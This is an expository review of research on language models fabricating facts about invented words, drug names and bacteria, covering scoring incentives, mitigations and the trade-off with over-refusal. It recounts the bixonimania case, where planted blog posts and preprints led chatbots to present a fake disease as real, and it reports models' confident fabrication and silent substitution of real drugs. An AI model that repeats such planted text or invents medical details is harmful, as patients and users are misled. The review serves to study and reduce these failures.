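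The link with coined words is a natural inference. A required field works much like a presupposition, because a compulsory box for "year first described" in a glossary program implies that every entry has such a year. GPT-5.5 might say in conversation that it has never heard of convulorrhea and still put a year in the box. None of these studies tested this. The newest GPT and Claude models in them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were tested on missing evidence rather than invented terms.

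### Why training favours an answer

Jung and Gonen cite Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) for the view that developers' training methods encourage models to answer even when uncertain. A student faces the same incentive in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing can't do worse on average than admitting ignorance and will usually do better.

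Penalizing wrong answers can make guessing worse than not answering. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and no answer earns zero, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

In Bang and colleagues' results on Wikipedia questions, the ranking of two models depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. GPT-4o answered 52.6% of all the questions correctly and about 43% wrongly, while Llama 3.1 405B answered 31.6% correctly and 12% wrongly. GPT-4o is well ahead if only correct answers count, but with one point off for each wrong answer, it scores about 9 and Llama scores 20. A developer who chose between them by correct answers alone would therefore get the model that guesses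 more.

This general incentive doesn't explain why models from the same company behave so differently. Anthropic trained both Haiku and Sonnet, yet one refused to fill in Usman's form and the other filled it in 90% of the time. Usman suggests that developers train models to treat following a format as a strict requirement and abstaining as a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict unless developers have trained them for that case. That would fit the results, but the paper doesn't include a test of it.

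A guessed date for an invented word is always wrong, so even the smallest penalty for wrong answers would make guessing worse than not answering. But training includes very few invented terms. Nearly every unfamiliar term in an exam question is real, and guessing about it sometimes earns the point. A model that can barely tell rare terms from invented ones will therefore guess about invented ones too.

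## Does a more plausible form draw more fabrication?

The incentive to guess explains why a model might describe any unfamiliar term, but not which invented terms it will describe most often. If good form encourages fabrication, a model asked the same question about two invented terms should make up more facts about the plausible one than the awkward one. Jung and Gonen's collection allows a rough check of this, and an experiment with invented drug names tests it more directly.

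### Small correlations in PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen asked seven open models four questions about each invention, covering its existence, meaning, date and place. For each invention they counted how many of the 28 replies treated it as real, then compared this count with five features of the invention.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column of the table shows how many of the seven models had a correlation with the same sign as the overall one.

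| Feature of the invention | Correlation with hallucination | Models that agree in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a language model gives it | 0.19 | 7 |
| Highest surprisal where one word meets the next | −0.20 | 7 |
| Similarity to the real term behind it | 0.21 | 7 |
| Similarity between its words, by fastText | 0.11 | 6 |
| Similarity between its words, by e5, a neural text-comparison model | −0.03 | 4 |

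So all seven models hallucinated somewhat more about inventions that were more probable, joined their words more smoothly or stayed closer to a real term. The effects are small. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, and it is about 4% for each of the first three features. With a correlation of 0.2, the more probable of two randomly chosen inventions would also draw more hallucinations roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

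The three features overlap, so their shares should not be added to get 12%. For example, "urodynamic carotid stenosis" contains the name of a real condition, carotid stenosis, which is a narrowing of the arteries in the neck. The invented term therefore resembles a real one and also contains a sequence of words that is common in models' training data.

The true relationship could be stronger or weaker than these figures. Twenty-eight replies give only a rough estimate of how often models describe a given invention, and random error in such estimates usually weakens a correlation. But the analysis did not control for the subject or length of the inventions, and these may account for some of the correlation. Silent substitution could also contribute to the third result, because a model is more likely to answer about a real term by mistake if the invention closely resembles it.

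Jung and Gonen conclude that models hallucinate more about inventions that look more plausible. But these features measure what is plausible to a language model, and it is hard to check whether people find the same inventions plausible. The two people who rated the terms had a kappa of only 0.056, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For names of events and other things, their kappa was 0.32. If people can't agree on which terms look plausible, their ratings can't predict much about a model's behaviour.

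None of the five features directly measures whether a single word is well built from its morphemes. Three of them concern how well separate words fit together, and the overall probability of a phrase also depends partly on that fit.

### Familiar words and blended words

Comparing two of the medical sets in PhantomBench addresses the question about morphemes more closely. The published examples from one set, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "myelopathy carcinomas", combine whole real words. Those from the other are single blended words, such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". The table shows how often six models hallucinated when asked what the terms meant and when they originated.

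| Model | Meaning, recombined words | Meaning, blended words | Date, recombined words | Date, blended words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 24.2% | 42.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.9% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 17.9% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.6% | 17.2% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 73.8% |
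| Average | 47.0% | 22.1% | 20.8% | 18.3% |

Every model explained the recombined terms more often than the blended words, on average about twice as often. The blended word "clutterine" ends like many drug names, while the recombined term "hemophilia lymphoma" is an odd pairing of two diseases. Models may therefore be more likely to give a meaning for an invented term when it contains familiar whole words than when it is a single well-formed word.

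The gap is smaller for dates, where the averages differ by only 2.5 percentage points and Gemma 3 invented dates more often for the blended words. The familiar words may mainly give models something to interpret. A model can explain "hemophilia lymphoma" as a lymphoma in someone with haemophilia. The scoring counts that explanation as a hallucination unless it includes a caveat, even if the model invents nothing else.

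The comparison is also uncontrolled. The two sets come from different sources and differ in the number of words per term and in how strange the spelling looks. The source of the blended words includes drugs as well as diseases. A single odd word can look like a typing error, so a model may suggest a correction, which counts as abstention. A fair test would change the parts of a word and keep everything else the same.

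### Names that encode a category

Drug names suit such a test because their endings have agreed meanings. "Ampicillin", for instance, ends in "-cillin", which identifies it as an antibiotic related to penicillin. The World Health Organization standardises many of these endings in its system of international nonproprietary names, so that a name indicates the drug's chemical or pharmacological class. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an American Medical Association list of 655 such elements, each with a definition and an example.

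Species names also follow fixed rules. Münch, Safaei and colleagues explain in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* that the first word of a bacterium's name is its genus, a group of closely related species. For example, *Escherichia coli* and *Escherichia albertii* are both rod-shaped gut bacteria. The second word distinguishes the species within the genus. Because the format is so regular, an invented name can look authentic even to a specialist.

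A model is usually right to infer something from these names. A new drug named "dimicillin" would probably be an antibiotic. But the ending "-cillin" doesn't show that the drug exists, and a model can't infer a dose, side effects or clinical trial results from it.

*Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), however, reports that language models rely too much on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

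### Dimicillin and dimiglimto

Mo and colleagues compared three kinds of name. They started with a real drug name, such as "ampicillin", and replaced its stem with an invented one of the same length to make a fake drug name, "dimicillin". They then replaced the ending as well to make a nonsense name, "dimiglimto". The invented stems follow English sound patterns and do not appear in Wikipedia or the Merriam-Webster dictionary. They also searched Google for each fake drug name to confirm that nobody sold or described a medication by that name.

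"Dimicillin" and "dimiglimto" both begin with "dimi", but only "dimicillin" has a real drug ending, "-cillin". This resembles the psychologists' comparison of "woodness" with "woodnels", except that "dimi", unlike "wood", is invented.

The researchers gave ten models two tasks. The first was a multiple-choice question about what a name meant. The options were a definition that matched the name's real ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the second, the models answered questions such as "Is dimicillin effective and appropriate for treating bacterial infections?" Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each answer treated the drug as real. Its judgments matched human labels on 92% of a sample of 300 answers.

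Across the two tasks, the real endings made models more likely to choose the matching definition for the fake drugs than for the nonsense names, and more likely to treat the fake drugs as real. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of Google's Gemini, than in models with 7 billion parameters.

Two medical models, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, often accepted real, fake and nonsense names alike in the open-ended task. A plausible ending can add little fabrication in a model that already accepts almost any name, as with the Bielik models that described nearly every invented athlete.

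In the open-ended task, OLMo-3-7B treated 39% of the fake drugs as real, Qwen2.5-7B 36%, and Meditron3, a medical version of that Qwen model, 71%. For the real drugs, the published figures average 55%, 74% and 86% respectively. OLMo therefore accepted the fake drugs about 70% as often as the real ones, partly because it failed to recognise so many real ones.

The question itself might have led the models to treat the name as a real drug, because it places the name in a medical context and mentions a condition that suits the ending. Mo and colleagues therefore also asked only "What is dimicillin?" Models still tended to treat the fake drugs as real and invent properties for them. The same happened when the researchers attached drug endings to everyday words, as in "tablecillin", so the ending alone can apparently be enough to suggest a drug.

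### How consistent the effect is

The effect of an ending varies a lot between names. For three of the models, Mo and colleagues measured how much more probability a model gave to the matching answer for each fake drug than for comparable nonsense names. The matching answer was the correct definition in the multiple-choice task and "Yes" in the open-ended task. They counted a name as standing out if the average difference minus its standard deviation was greater than 0.1.

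By this standard, 23% to 33% of the fake drugs stood out in the multiple-choice task, depending on the model, but none of the 653 did in the open-ended task. A real ending therefore seems to help a model select a drug class more reliably than it makes the model answer "yes" to a question about treatment. However, "yes" is a crude measure of whether the model treats the drug as real, because a model can treat a drug as real and still answer that it is ineffective.

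The strongest effects often came from endings for inhibitors, drugs that block a particular protein, perhaps because these endings have very specific meanings. The paper's main text says that few endings worked reliably across ten invented stems, but an appendix says that many did.

The experiment also doesn't show why the endings have this effect. "Dimicillin" is better formed as a drug name than "dimiglimto", but it also looks more like "ampicillin" and other drugs in that class. A model might recognise "-cillin" as a meaningful ending, or it might respond to the same letters wherever they appear. Testing a reordered name such as "cillindimi" would help distinguish these explanations.

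### Inferences and invented details

If a model says only that dimicillin is probably an antibiotic, it has made a reasonable guess. The replies in this experiment often went much further. Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers that treated a fake drug as real and checked their claims against information about real drugs. They sorted the answers into three groups:

- 22 answers (31%) contained only claims that they could trace to real drugs.
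- 33 (47%) combined such claims with invented ones.
- 15 (21%) contained no claims that they could trace to a real drug.

About two thirds of these answers therefore included invented details that can't be inferred from a drug name's ending. The traceable claims were often misleading too. Models commonly presented a fake drug as another name for a real one and then described the real drug's properties, so a patient could be given accurate facts about the wrong medicine. Jung and Gonen found similar silent substitutions.

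Most of the answers expressed no doubt. Gemini 3 Flash expressed uncertainty in 1.8% of the answers in which it accepted a fake drug, compared with 27% for OLMo and 34% for Meditron. The researchers counted any hedging as uncertainty, including a remark that the model had inferred the answer from the name's ending.

Models also seldom explained that they had relied on the ending. The researchers took 70 real drug names that the models seemed to identify by their endings, replaced the stems with invented ones, and asked the models to justify their choices in the multiple-choice task.

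| Model | Fake drugs given the matching definition | Explanations that mentioned the ending |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 26 of 70 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 of 70 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 42 of 70 | 2 |

Because the invented stem gave the models no useful information, only the ending of the name could point them to the right definition. Yet Meditron mentioned the ending in only two of its 42 explanations, so a user who asks it to explain an answer may not learn that the answer is a guess based on a few letters.

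### The same shortcut with real drugs

Models can also rely on endings when they answer questions about real drugs. To measure this, Mo and colleagues used a fourth kind of name, which keeps the real stem but has an invented ending, such as "ampiglimto". They compared the probability p that a model gave to the matching answer for each of the four names:

affix score = (p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)) ÷ (p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto))

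stem score = (p(ampiglimto) − p(dimiglimto)) ÷ (p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto))

The denominator is the total advantage of the real name over nonsense. The affix score is the share of that advantage that comes from the ending alone, and the stem score is the share that comes from the stem alone. The holistic score is the remainder, which reflects information available to the model only when both parts appear together.

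Suppose the four probabilities are 0.90 for "ampicillin", 0.70 for "dimicillin", 0.20 for "ampiglimto" and 0.10 for "dimiglimto". The total advantage is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The affix score is then (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, the stem score is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, and the holistic score is the remaining 0.125. In this made-up case, the model would identify ampicillin mainly by its ending. The actual scores are averages over ten sets of invented parts. A score can exceed 1 if the model favours the answer more strongly for the fake name than for the real one.

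In the multiple-choice task, the affix score was clearly the highest of the three for 120 of the 653 real drugs with OLMo, 206 with Qwen and 204 with Meditron. In the open-ended task, these counts fell to 80, 110 and 39. For many of the other drugs, the models did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense.

OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each drug appears in it. Rarer drugs tended to have higher affix scores in the multiple-choice task, with a correlation of −0.21 between frequency and score. The open-ended task showed no significant relationship. Still, the multiple-choice result fits the idea that a model relies on a word's form when it has learned little about the word.

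How the tokenizer split the names did not explain the scores. In all three models, the affix score had no significant association with how close the split was to the true boundary between stem and ending.

Relying on a drug name's ending can lead to false statements about a real medicine. When asked whether antazoline treats allergic conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye, OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels. This is true of naphazoline, which has a similar ending, but antazoline is an antihistamine. For the experimental cancer drug seliciclib, OLMo cited clinical trials of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". Minocycline and zolpidem had high holistic scores, and OLMo's answers did not mix them up with related drugs. These four cases don't measure how often such errors occur, but they show how the same tendency could harm people who ask only about real medicines.

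### Where the ending takes effect

Mo and colleagues also studied how a name's ending influences the answer inside OLMo and Qwen. They ran the models on a nonsense name and copied in activity from a run on a fake drug with a real ending. This had a strong effect at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, roughly layers 2 to 10. In later layers, the effect was strongest at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Copying activity from a name with a real stem and an invented ending had much less effect.

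This suggests that the model first adds the meaning of the ending to its representation of the whole name, then passes that meaning on to the point where the model answers. The early part of this process overlaps with detokenization.

The researchers then trained a single direction in OLMo's activity to control the choice between the matching definition and "non-existent drug". Steering strongly along this direction at layer 8 switched the model's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the fake drugs it had confidently matched to a definition. Steering the opposite way changed the answer in 76% of the cases where the model had confidently favoured "non-existent drug". Random directions had almost no effect.

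The result is some evidence that familiar morphemes can make a model treat a coined word more like a known one. But it does not establish that an ending activates the familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues found. The researchers trained their direction to switch between two answers to a multiple-choice question, so it could represent a drug class, a judgement about whether the drug exists, or a mixture of both.

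Mo and colleagues also tracked how OLMo changed during training. It learned the right class earlier for drugs that it identified by their endings than for drugs that it identified by their full names. The model therefore learned what endings meant before it learned much about many individual drugs. This is an efficient way to learn a regular naming system, but it also allows the model to describe a drug that nobody has made.

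### Pokémon on a medication list

An invented name can pass as a medicine without a drug-like ending. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can recognise fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues' summary, models mistook the names of Pokémon, creatures in a video game series, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists.

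The games' creators coined these names for imaginary animals, so any resemblance to a drug name is accidental. The medication list itself may have caused much of the fabrication, because it presupposes that its entries are medicines, much as the question "Where was it discovered?" presupposes that something exists.

The finding doesn't rule out an effect of form, because some Pokémon names may look more like drug names than others. To measure that effect, researchers could put more and less drug-like names in the same position on the same list and compare how often models accept them. They could also ask about the names without a list to see how much the list contributes.

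### Two hundred invented bacteria

Münch and colleagues designed a test in which invented names become gradually more realistic. They made 200 names for bacteria, in four sets of 50:

| How they made the names | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| Real genus and invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| Invented genus and real species | Pseudobacterium coli |

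They asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each bacterium as "limited", "intermediate" or "extensive". Two of the three versions of the question also allowed "NA", for no information, and one of those two explained what each label meant. Each version used the same wording for every name, so differences between the sets would have to come from the names.

The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, while the weakest did so in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a partial hallucination, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%. This broader measure is strict for the version without "NA", where "limited" is the lowest level a model can choose.

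These overall ranges show that models differ widely, but they combine all four sets of names, so they can't show whether "Escherichia phantasmus" misled the models more often than "Blue Apple" did. If the weakest models claimed to know both equally often, their problem would be a general willingness to claim knowledge. If they did so mainly for the Latin names, that would support an effect of form.

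Comparing the sets would also show which part of a realistic name matters. A model can infer likely traits from a real genus, since a new species of Escherichia would probably share many traits with its relatives. The species name "coli" is much less informative because it does not identify a group of related bacteria. If models claimed more knowledge of "Escherichia phantasmus" than of "Pseudobacterium coli", they might be relying on information about the genus. If they claimed about the same amount for both, a familiar word in either position might be enough to prompt the claims.

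Claiming to know about a bacterium is also different from inventing facts about it. The test resembles the overclaiming questionnaires that psychologists give to people, and a model that rates its knowledge "intermediate" has not yet said anything false about where the species lives or what diseases it causes. *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models for Microbial Phenotype Annotation* tested more than 50 models on the traits of real microbes and found that the models were more accurate when they reported more confidence. To learn whether a high self-rating for an invented species also predicts a detailed description of it, researchers would have to ask the same models for the facts.

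## Getting a model to say that a word is new

If a model guesses at unfamiliar terms because nearly all of them are real, it will also guess at an invented one unless something stops it. Users and developers can reduce such guesses by changing the wording of a question, training the model, reading its internal activity, or letting it search the web. Most of these methods also make the model more likely to decline to define words it could have explained.

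### The reply to aim for

A good reply to "What is convulorrhea?" might be: "I don't know this word. The ending '-rrhea' usually means a flow and 'convul-' suggests convulsions, so it could mean a discharge during a seizure, but that is only a guess. Where did you come across it?"

The opening admission is correct whether the word is coined, rare or newer than the model's training text, whereas "There is no such word" would be wrong in the last two cases. The guess keeps the reply useful, since many unfamiliar words mean roughly what their parts suggest. The user's answer to the question can supply information that the word's form can't. A word from a handwritten prescription may be a misreading, one from a novel means whatever the novelist decided, and one from a recent journal may be a new technical term.

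This reply combines three kinds of abstention that Jung and Gonen distinguish: admitting ignorance, guessing from the word's parts and asking for context. Their classifier gave each reply only its best-fitting label, so their results don't show how often models combine these kinds. The reply should end with its question, because some of the abstentions they checked by hand went on to include false information.

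### Asking first and giving a warning

Models accept far fewer invented terms when asked whether the term exists than when asked what it means. A program could therefore ask whether a term exists first, and ask for its meaning only if the model answers yes. The model could then describe an invented term only after accepting it as real, so its hallucination rate could not exceed its acceptance rate.

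By this calculation, Gemini 3.6 Flash would describe at most 6.3% of the invented terms, compared with 41.6% when asked for the meaning directly. Gemma 3 12B would still describe up to 33.3%. These are estimates, because Jung and Gonen did not ask the questions in sequence. They also don't account for rare real terms that a model would wrongly reject at the first step and therefore not explain.

A general warning seems to do less. In the clinical test by Omar and colleagues, it prevented only about a third of the errors.

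A prompt can also give the model an explicit way to decline, like the "NA" option that Münch and colleagues offered for invented bacteria. The benefit depends on the model. Such an option in Usman's forms stopped GPT-5.5 from making things up but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An instruction can also be too strict, like the ban on guessing in *KoAGE*. Asking the model to guess and to label its guess as one would keep correct readings of transparent words.

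### Training a model to decline

Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, training changes what a model does by default. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that Jung and Gonen cite, first has a model answer a set of training questions. It then trains the model to add that it is sure after the answers it got right and unsure after those it got wrong.

The labels in this method depend on what the particular model has learned, which is important for rare words. If a model has never learned "galactorrhea", training it to give the dictionary definition would reward it for answering without knowledge of the word. If it has learned the word, training it to decline would teach it to withhold a definition it could give.

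Other kinds of training can make models less likely to abstain. Jung and Gonen cite research showing that models optimised for helpfulness refuse less often, even when a question has no answer, and training for reasoning can have a similar effect. The mixed results of successive Gemini models suggest that progress on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

Coined words would be convenient training material because a program can make as many as developers need. Jung and Gonen's program is designed to generate new ones from any list of real terms, partly because a fixed set might end up in the training text of later models. But a model might learn to recognise the program's style instead of the limits of its own knowledge, and then decline to explain real terms that look like blends. To guard against this, developers could add rare real terms of this kind to the training set and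 test the model on coined words from a different source.

### A warning from the model's own activity

Developers who can read a model's internal activity could use a familiarity signal to change the reply or to show a warning next to it. Steering towards refusal has worked in some experiments, but Che and Li found that changing a single feature by a natural amount hardly affected abstention. For a warning, a separate probe can read the signal even if the model doesn't act on it. A warning would therefore suit models like Bielik, which described invented athletes even though its internal activity marked them as unfamiliar.

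Brzezinka's probe distinguished invented athletes from obscure real ones less reliably than from famous ones, so a detector sensitive enough to catch most invented names would also flag many obscure real ones. The warning "This model may know little about this term" would be fair in both cases, but "This term does not exist" would often be false.

A familiarity signal also can't show whether what a model has learned is true. If the training text describes an invented disease as real, the disease may look familiar.

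### When a search finds nothing

Many chatbots can search the web and add text from the results to the prompt before the model answers. If the search finds no page containing "convulorrhea", the model has evidence that the word is new, which it could not get from the word's tokens alone.

Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude abstain on invented terms, probably because it returns no matches. They did not measure how often. Search can also help with real words, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on recent Korean neologisms. Because it can help with both, search is the most promising of these methods for reducing fabrication without increasing refusals.

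Jung and Gonen point out three limits of search. A search for a rare real term may return a few matches with little information about it, and the model may still invent the rest. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real things, so the model declines to answer when it shouldn't. Some organisations can't let a model search at all because of privacy, security or cost, including hospitals and security agencies, where errors can do the most harm.

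Near matches in search results could also mislead the model. A search engine that finds nothing for "convulorrhea" may return pages about convulsions, and the model might then describe convulsions instead.

The results also change once someone publishes the word. Jung and Gonen's paper contains "convulorrhea", so a search could now find it in a list of invented terms. That list would show a model that the word is made up, but pages that present an invented term as real are a greater risk.

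### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created such pages on purpose. She invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' replies. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two papers about it, starting in early 2024. The papers went on a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer reviewed.

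The team left many clues that the condition was fake. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means "the Lying Loser" and that his university and its city do not exist.

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May. It mentions "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It gives participants skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light. But someone skimming the paper would see a randomised trial with a highly significant result.

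The word itself was another clue, because medicine uses "-mania" for psychiatric conditions such as kleptomania. A reader who inferred the meaning from the word's parts would expect a compulsion rather than pink eyelids.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. A Slovak television report, ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), adds Perplexity to the systems that presented the disease as real for a time.

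Some of these replies answered direct questions about bixonimania, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens.

Nothing in the form of the word "bixonimania" suggests eyelids or blue light, so the chatbots must have been repeating the planted text. Those that described bixonimania in April 2024 probably found the text through live search, because the first blog post had appeared only that March and a model's training text usually ends months before its release.

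Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes Common Crawl more, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. That route could explain later replies, but the published accounts don't separate its effect from that of the other route. They also don't give a rate, so the case shows that planted text can mislead chatbots but not how often it does.

The invented disease then reached a medical journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, and called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this condition in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in *Cureus* on 27 November 2024. They had found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time in front of screens, so a disease caused by blue light fitted their argument. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the mention in a peer-reviewed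 journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

*Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. On 10 April, the preprint server withdrew the second planted paper, listed under Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". It had been online for almost two years. After press coverage that month, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. Search may also have helped, because it could now find articles about the hoax.

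### Vegetative electron microscopy

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a phrase made of real words that entered the scientific literature by accident and names no real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two errors. Software used to scan two journal articles from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English, apparently by mistake for "scanning electron microscopy". The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

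A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it online in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent research, then found it in other papers and suggested that the phrase came from the scanning error. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

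Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one extract, the 17 most likely completions from GPT-3.5 all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl.

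This is good evidence that the phrase was in the training text, but weaker evidence that the models would describe the technique as real, because a model given an extract from a paper tends to continue the paper. Asking "What is vegetative electron microscopy?" would test more directly whether they describe it as real.

People also found a meaning for the phrase. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a 2024 paper that used it, a spokesperson said the editor considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This is a sensible reading of the words, but the paper's sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

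Springer Nature had already retracted another paper containing the phrase, and the publisher MDPI had changed it to "scanning electron microscopy" in a third. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for signs of fraud, now looks for the phrase too. Removing it from training text is harder because, as Snoswell and colleagues note, a simple keyword filter would also delete articles that explain the mistake.

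Both cases show why a search-based system should not just count matches. A rule that required 20 matches would accept "vegetative electron microscopy" and reject many rare real terms. The system would do better to check whether the sources are independent and whether any of them explains the term. All the early pages about bixonimania came from one team, and a real laboratory technique normally has papers describing how to do it.

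### The cost of caution

Requiring stronger evidence that a word exists also excludes more real words. A word that came into use after the training cutoff may be as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one, and a rare technical term may be almost as unfamiliar. The problem is likely worse in languages with little training text, where even fairly ordinary words can be unfamiliar and a search finds fewer pages.

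Researchers therefore need to report fabrication about coined words together with refusal to explain real ones. The table compares four made-up systems. Each system could define all the real words correctly, so every refusal to explain one is an error. The last column applies the same error rates to 1,000 questions, 20 about coined words and 980 about real ones.

| System | Fabrications about 100 coined words | Refusals of 100 real words | Errors in 1,000 questions |
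|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Always declines | 0 | 100 | 980 |
| Cautious | 10 | 40 | 394 |
| Selective | 10 | 5 | 51 |

The system that always declines scores best if we count only fabrications, and the cautious and selective systems tie. But the cautious system refuses eight times as many real words as the selective one. Bang and colleagues were able to show such differences because they reported both fabrications and wrongful refusals.

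The total number of errors also can't show which system is best, because an invented treatment can do more harm than an unnecessary "I don't know". The system that always answers makes the fewest errors because coined words are rare in this example, but it fabricates every time it meets one. Compared with always answering, the selective system makes 18 fewer fabrications and 49 more refusals, so it is better if one fabrication is at least 2.7 times as harmful as one refusal. The cautious system is better than always answering if one fabrication is at least about 22 times as harmful.

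A refusal also does less harm when it comes with a guess at the meaning. A user who asks about "galactorrhea" and gets only "I don't know" learns nothing. If the model adds that "galacto-" refers to milk and "-rrhea" to a flow, the user has the right meaning and knows to check it. A test that counts both replies as the same refusal will understate the usefulness of a model that offers guesses that it labels as guesses.
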